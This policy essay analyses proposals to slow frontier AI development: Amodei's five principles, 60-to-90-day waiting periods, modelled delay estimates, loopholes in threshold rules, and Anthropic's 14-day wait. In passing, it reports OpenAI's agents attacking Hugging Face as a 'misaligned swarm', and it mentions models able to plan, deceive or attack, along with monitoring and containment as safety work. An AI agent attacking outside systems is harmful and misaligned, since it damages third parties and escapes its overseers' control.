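Under all of these rules, developers can approach a threshold as fast as they like. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about the speed of AI development, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 people had signed it when it appeared and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Fist and Khan's *should we pace ai self improvement* later counted more than 1,300 signatures. The letter warned that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research and that the effect on progress was hard to predict. Its central request, which Fist and Khan quote, was for the government to back international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

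The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but didn't say how much slowing would be enough. This made the letter easier to sign, because people who want ten more years and people who only want the option of a few extra months can both support building the tools.

Dario Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned swarm of agents might do with greater capabilities. He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

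He favoured a system of checkpoints rather than a halt to training. Under this system, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes it, a model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. Some of the coordination between companies might need exemptions from antitrust law. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to begin setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

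On 30 November, a few hours before OpenAI's text appeared, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. Risk assessment requirements. Companies must assess a new frontier model's risks, including those from alignment, monitoring and security, whenever they begin training it or using it internally, as well as for commercial release. They must publicly disclose serious incidents attributed to the model.
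2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, must test frontier models. The government can block a model's release, training or internal use if it presents an unacceptable risk to the public, but must follow a well-defined process.
3. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Independent evaluators inside each company judge whether its safety practices are adequate and check that they work as the company describes.
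4. A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, companies may not use a significantly more capable frontier model to make later frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen this wait substantially.
5. Pacing the frontier. Once a model reaches certain levels of capability, the authorities can stop a company from training or deploying it unless there have been "corresponding improvements" in safety and security.

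Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies that obey the federal law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Risk assessments, tests and evaluators help show how much safety work a company has done and how much it needs. The "pacing the frontier" principle then applies the threshold meaning, but the word "corresponding" leaves a loophole. If it means as much safety as the new capability requires, a company that is far behind has to catch up before it continues. If it means that safety must improve by as much as capability has, the same company could pass every time and never catch up. Anyone who turns this principle into a law will have to choose between these two meanings.

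### What a speed limit adds

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to improve the next generation of AI. It already happens in small ways, such as when a model writes code to filter training data. Amodei uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean models that build their own successors, which build theirs, without people intervening or understanding what is going on. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

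The government can enforce a waiting period without knowing where the danger threshold is or judging whether a model is safe. The wait applies to every significantly stronger model, including one whose dangers nobody has noticed yet, and gives people at least two months to study each model before developers use it to build the next one.

A waiting period also adds a step to capability research that AI can't shorten. A 60-day wait still lasts 60 days when AI does research five times as fast, just as an 18-month trial still takes 18 months. This partly offsets the danger of equal acceleration, which arises because such fixed-time steps fall mostly on safety research.

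But capability research doesn't stop during the wait, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose they work 1.5 times as fast with each new model as with the one before. In 60 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by only 20 days. Six such models would delay it by about four months. Each wait sets research back further once models arrive less than 60 days apart, since researchers then fall two or more models behind.

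Gould and Bostock (2026) reach a similar result in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They use a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Li Gan used in his scenario. Lifland (2026) gives the group's own estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI R&D (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
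|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait, or 60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same group's modelling, so neither is much of a check on the other.

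These delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form wouldn't provide the time he wants. He can reply that the agency could lengthen the wait, and that blocking unsafe models could add far more delay than the speed limit does. The estimates also leave out part of the benefit. With two months to examine each model, people may find a problem that they would otherwise have passed on to its successor, even if superintelligence arrives only four months later.

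### How each kind of rule can fail

A company could avoid the waiting period by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significant". It could also disagree with the government about which research counts as improving capabilities, since the same experiment can improve both capabilities and safety. And it could obey the rule without using the waiting period for safety work, since a speed limit doesn't require that work or stop a developer from going ahead if it is unfinished when the period ends.

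Some critics think the proposed limit is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, who says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Lifland finds waiting periods promising but wants longer ones. He would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI R&D than block models one at a time. That limit is easier to state than a limit on capability, but it restricts only research effort, so capabilities could still speed up if researchers found ways to do more with the same chips.

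Threshold rules fail when people misjudge a model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case is doomed because nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. They fear "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. If they are right, a threshold rule loses the appeal of lasting exactly as long as the safety work takes, because a regulator who wrongly believes the work is complete provides no extra time.

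Lifland agrees that disputes over individual models are hard to avoid with today's methods of assessing risk. He would still let the government block models, because he trusts companies less than the government to weigh the public's interests against their own. The two kinds of rule can also complement each other. A waiting period gives evaluators time to find what a quick test missed, and if the wait turns out to be too short, the government can extend it by blocking the model.

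A threshold can also be so high that it rarely applies. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's legislative proposal. It would have let the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). In a public post that Common Dreams quotes, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that Anthropic's lobbying contradicts what Amodei's essays call for. He says the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is an industry-written draft from October, which allowed blocking only for imminent catastrophic harm and would have overridden certain state laws. He agrees with much of the November essay and would welcome the company's support for a strong bill.

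The word "imminent" matters because some safety work takes a fixed amount of time. If a defence takes 18 months to build, a government that can act only when the harm is about to happen will start too late to finish it in time. The government could still stop the model, but it would have to hold the model back for most of those 18 months, which a law covering only imminent harm may not allow.

Two other proposals show how far apart lawmakers were. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators in the US Senate wanted a duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models, but also wanted to override state AI laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and a pause in advanced AI development until there are comprehensive federal rules. The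 ban would limit capability however much safety work was done. It makes sense for someone who believes that R(C) becomes impossibly high above human level, or that nobody could ever verify that a developer had met it.

### What Anthropic has tried so far

Anthropic has begun a small version of Amodei's plan. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, although safety and security researchers can use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long main training run, from November 2026 to January 2027. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then.

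So the company is using a speed limit for the 14 days and a threshold for the training run. The threshold seems to have mattered less so far. In Lifland's model, putting off pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's R&D continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The company did use the time. According to Mynavi News, it moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company's models found many of these issues and that several of its most senior capability researchers were among the staff moved. Moving staff this way slows capabilities work as well as speeding up safety work.

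Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days. The blogger does believe that Anthropic delayed something, because it told investors in October that it had put off a training run by more than a month, and lying to them would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the rest if the company gave them enough access and let them publish their findings.

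### How much time is enough

How much Amodei's one or two years, the AI Futures Project's "many years" or the leads that other researchers discuss would help depends on how much safety work remains and how much of it is slow. In the running example, at fivefold speed, developers have about eight months for fixed-time work before AI systems reach the threshold. Any slowdown adds directly to those eight months, as long as the other safety work doesn't slow down too.

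| Extra time before the threshold | Fixed-time work that developers could finish |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| 3 months | 11 months |
| 126 days, as from a 60-day wait | 1 year |
| 1 to 2 years | 1.7 to 2.7 years |
| 2 to 3 years | 2.7 to 3.7 years |
| 10 years | 10.7 years |

Amodei's estimate makes sense if the slow work takes no more than two or three years, and his list of what to do with the time suggests he expects this. He wants better monitoring and containment of models, alignment research, ways of seeing what happens inside models, and better tests. People can do most of this on existing models. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't plan, deceive or attack well enough to be worth studying for these dangers. Nate Soares would count the time lost by not slowing down then as a serious loss, since people could have spent it on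 the long chains of conceptual work that he thinks alignment needs.

The AI Futures Project expects the work to take much longer. Lifland writes that people are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. He doesn't say how much of the work AI could speed up. Many years of it could be work that takes a fixed time, or there could be too much of the other work for AI to finish soon enough. If the part that AI can speed up would take 50 years at today's speed, it would still take 10 years at five times that speed, and AI systems reach the threshold after 2 years.

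Part of the disagreement may be about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and each year of slowdown halves it. After two years it is 5%, which fits Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Getting it below 0.1% takes eight years. Two people who agree on how much each year helps could therefore ask for very different delays. But Amodei now also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and in this example two years wouldn't be enough for that.

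Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, compares a lead of three months with one of two to three years. The difference matters most for serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. If AI systems think 15 times as fast as people, as in the Open Philanthropy researcher's estimate, three months allow less than four years of serial research, while two years allow 30. One of Soares's 25-year chains would fit only into the longer lead. A three-month lead might still be enough if most of the remaining work is experiments that AI systems can run in parallel.

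A country that slows down alone can delay only by the length of its lead before others catch up. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. An extra year or two would exceed that lead, so on Amodei's figures the United States would need China to slow down as well, willingly or not. He therefore wants tighter export controls on AI chips, along with talks. Lifland would have the United States pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

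### When to slow down

If developers can hold back for only a limited time, they also have to decide when to do it. Joe Carlsmith sees a case for waiting until the "sweet spot", when AI can help a great deal with safety but can't yet take over. Suppose developers can hold back for one year in total. If AI makes safety research twice as fast today, using that year now would produce two years' worth of work. Using it in the sweet spot, when AI might make the research ten times as fast, would produce ten years' worth.

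The timing of a delay matters much less for work that takes a fixed amount of time, such as running a trial or passing a new law. A year's delay gives that work one more year whether the delay comes early or late, as long as people can already start. The case for a later delay is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to do most of the remaining work. Amodei seems to think developers have already reached a good moment for one. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

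Carlsmith himself doubts that restraint is a fixed amount that people use up, since practice may make the next slowdown easier. Lifland likes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly because it is practice. If practice helps, saving all restraint for the sweet spot would be a mistake, because companies would be trying it for the first time when it mattered most. But a slowdown that demands a lot and achieves little could make people less willing to try again. Short waits that demand little carry less of that risk than a long pause.

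### Doubts about slowing down at all

Boaz Barak doubts that a pause is feasible or that governments would use the time well. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work for safety reasons in 2026, but this is weak evidence against him because the slowdowns were short, partial measures by single companies, not governments. The competing proposals in Washington give his doubts some support, since a government that began a pause without choosing among them might spend much of it deciding. His doubts are a weaker objection to a waiting period, because companies and evaluators could use that time before the government settled on a plan.

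Amodei also rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to lose its benefits, and believes that people can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they can't. His critics could answer that a company racing against others is badly placed to notice when AI can't be built safely.

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He has a point that a company can delay a model when it finds a problem, without making others wait needlessly. This may be enough for dangers that a company can find by testing its own model before anyone is hurt. It protects others less when a company misses a danger, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked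 Hugging Face. A company that delays alone also can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same, and the longer the safety work takes, the more it stands to lose by waiting.
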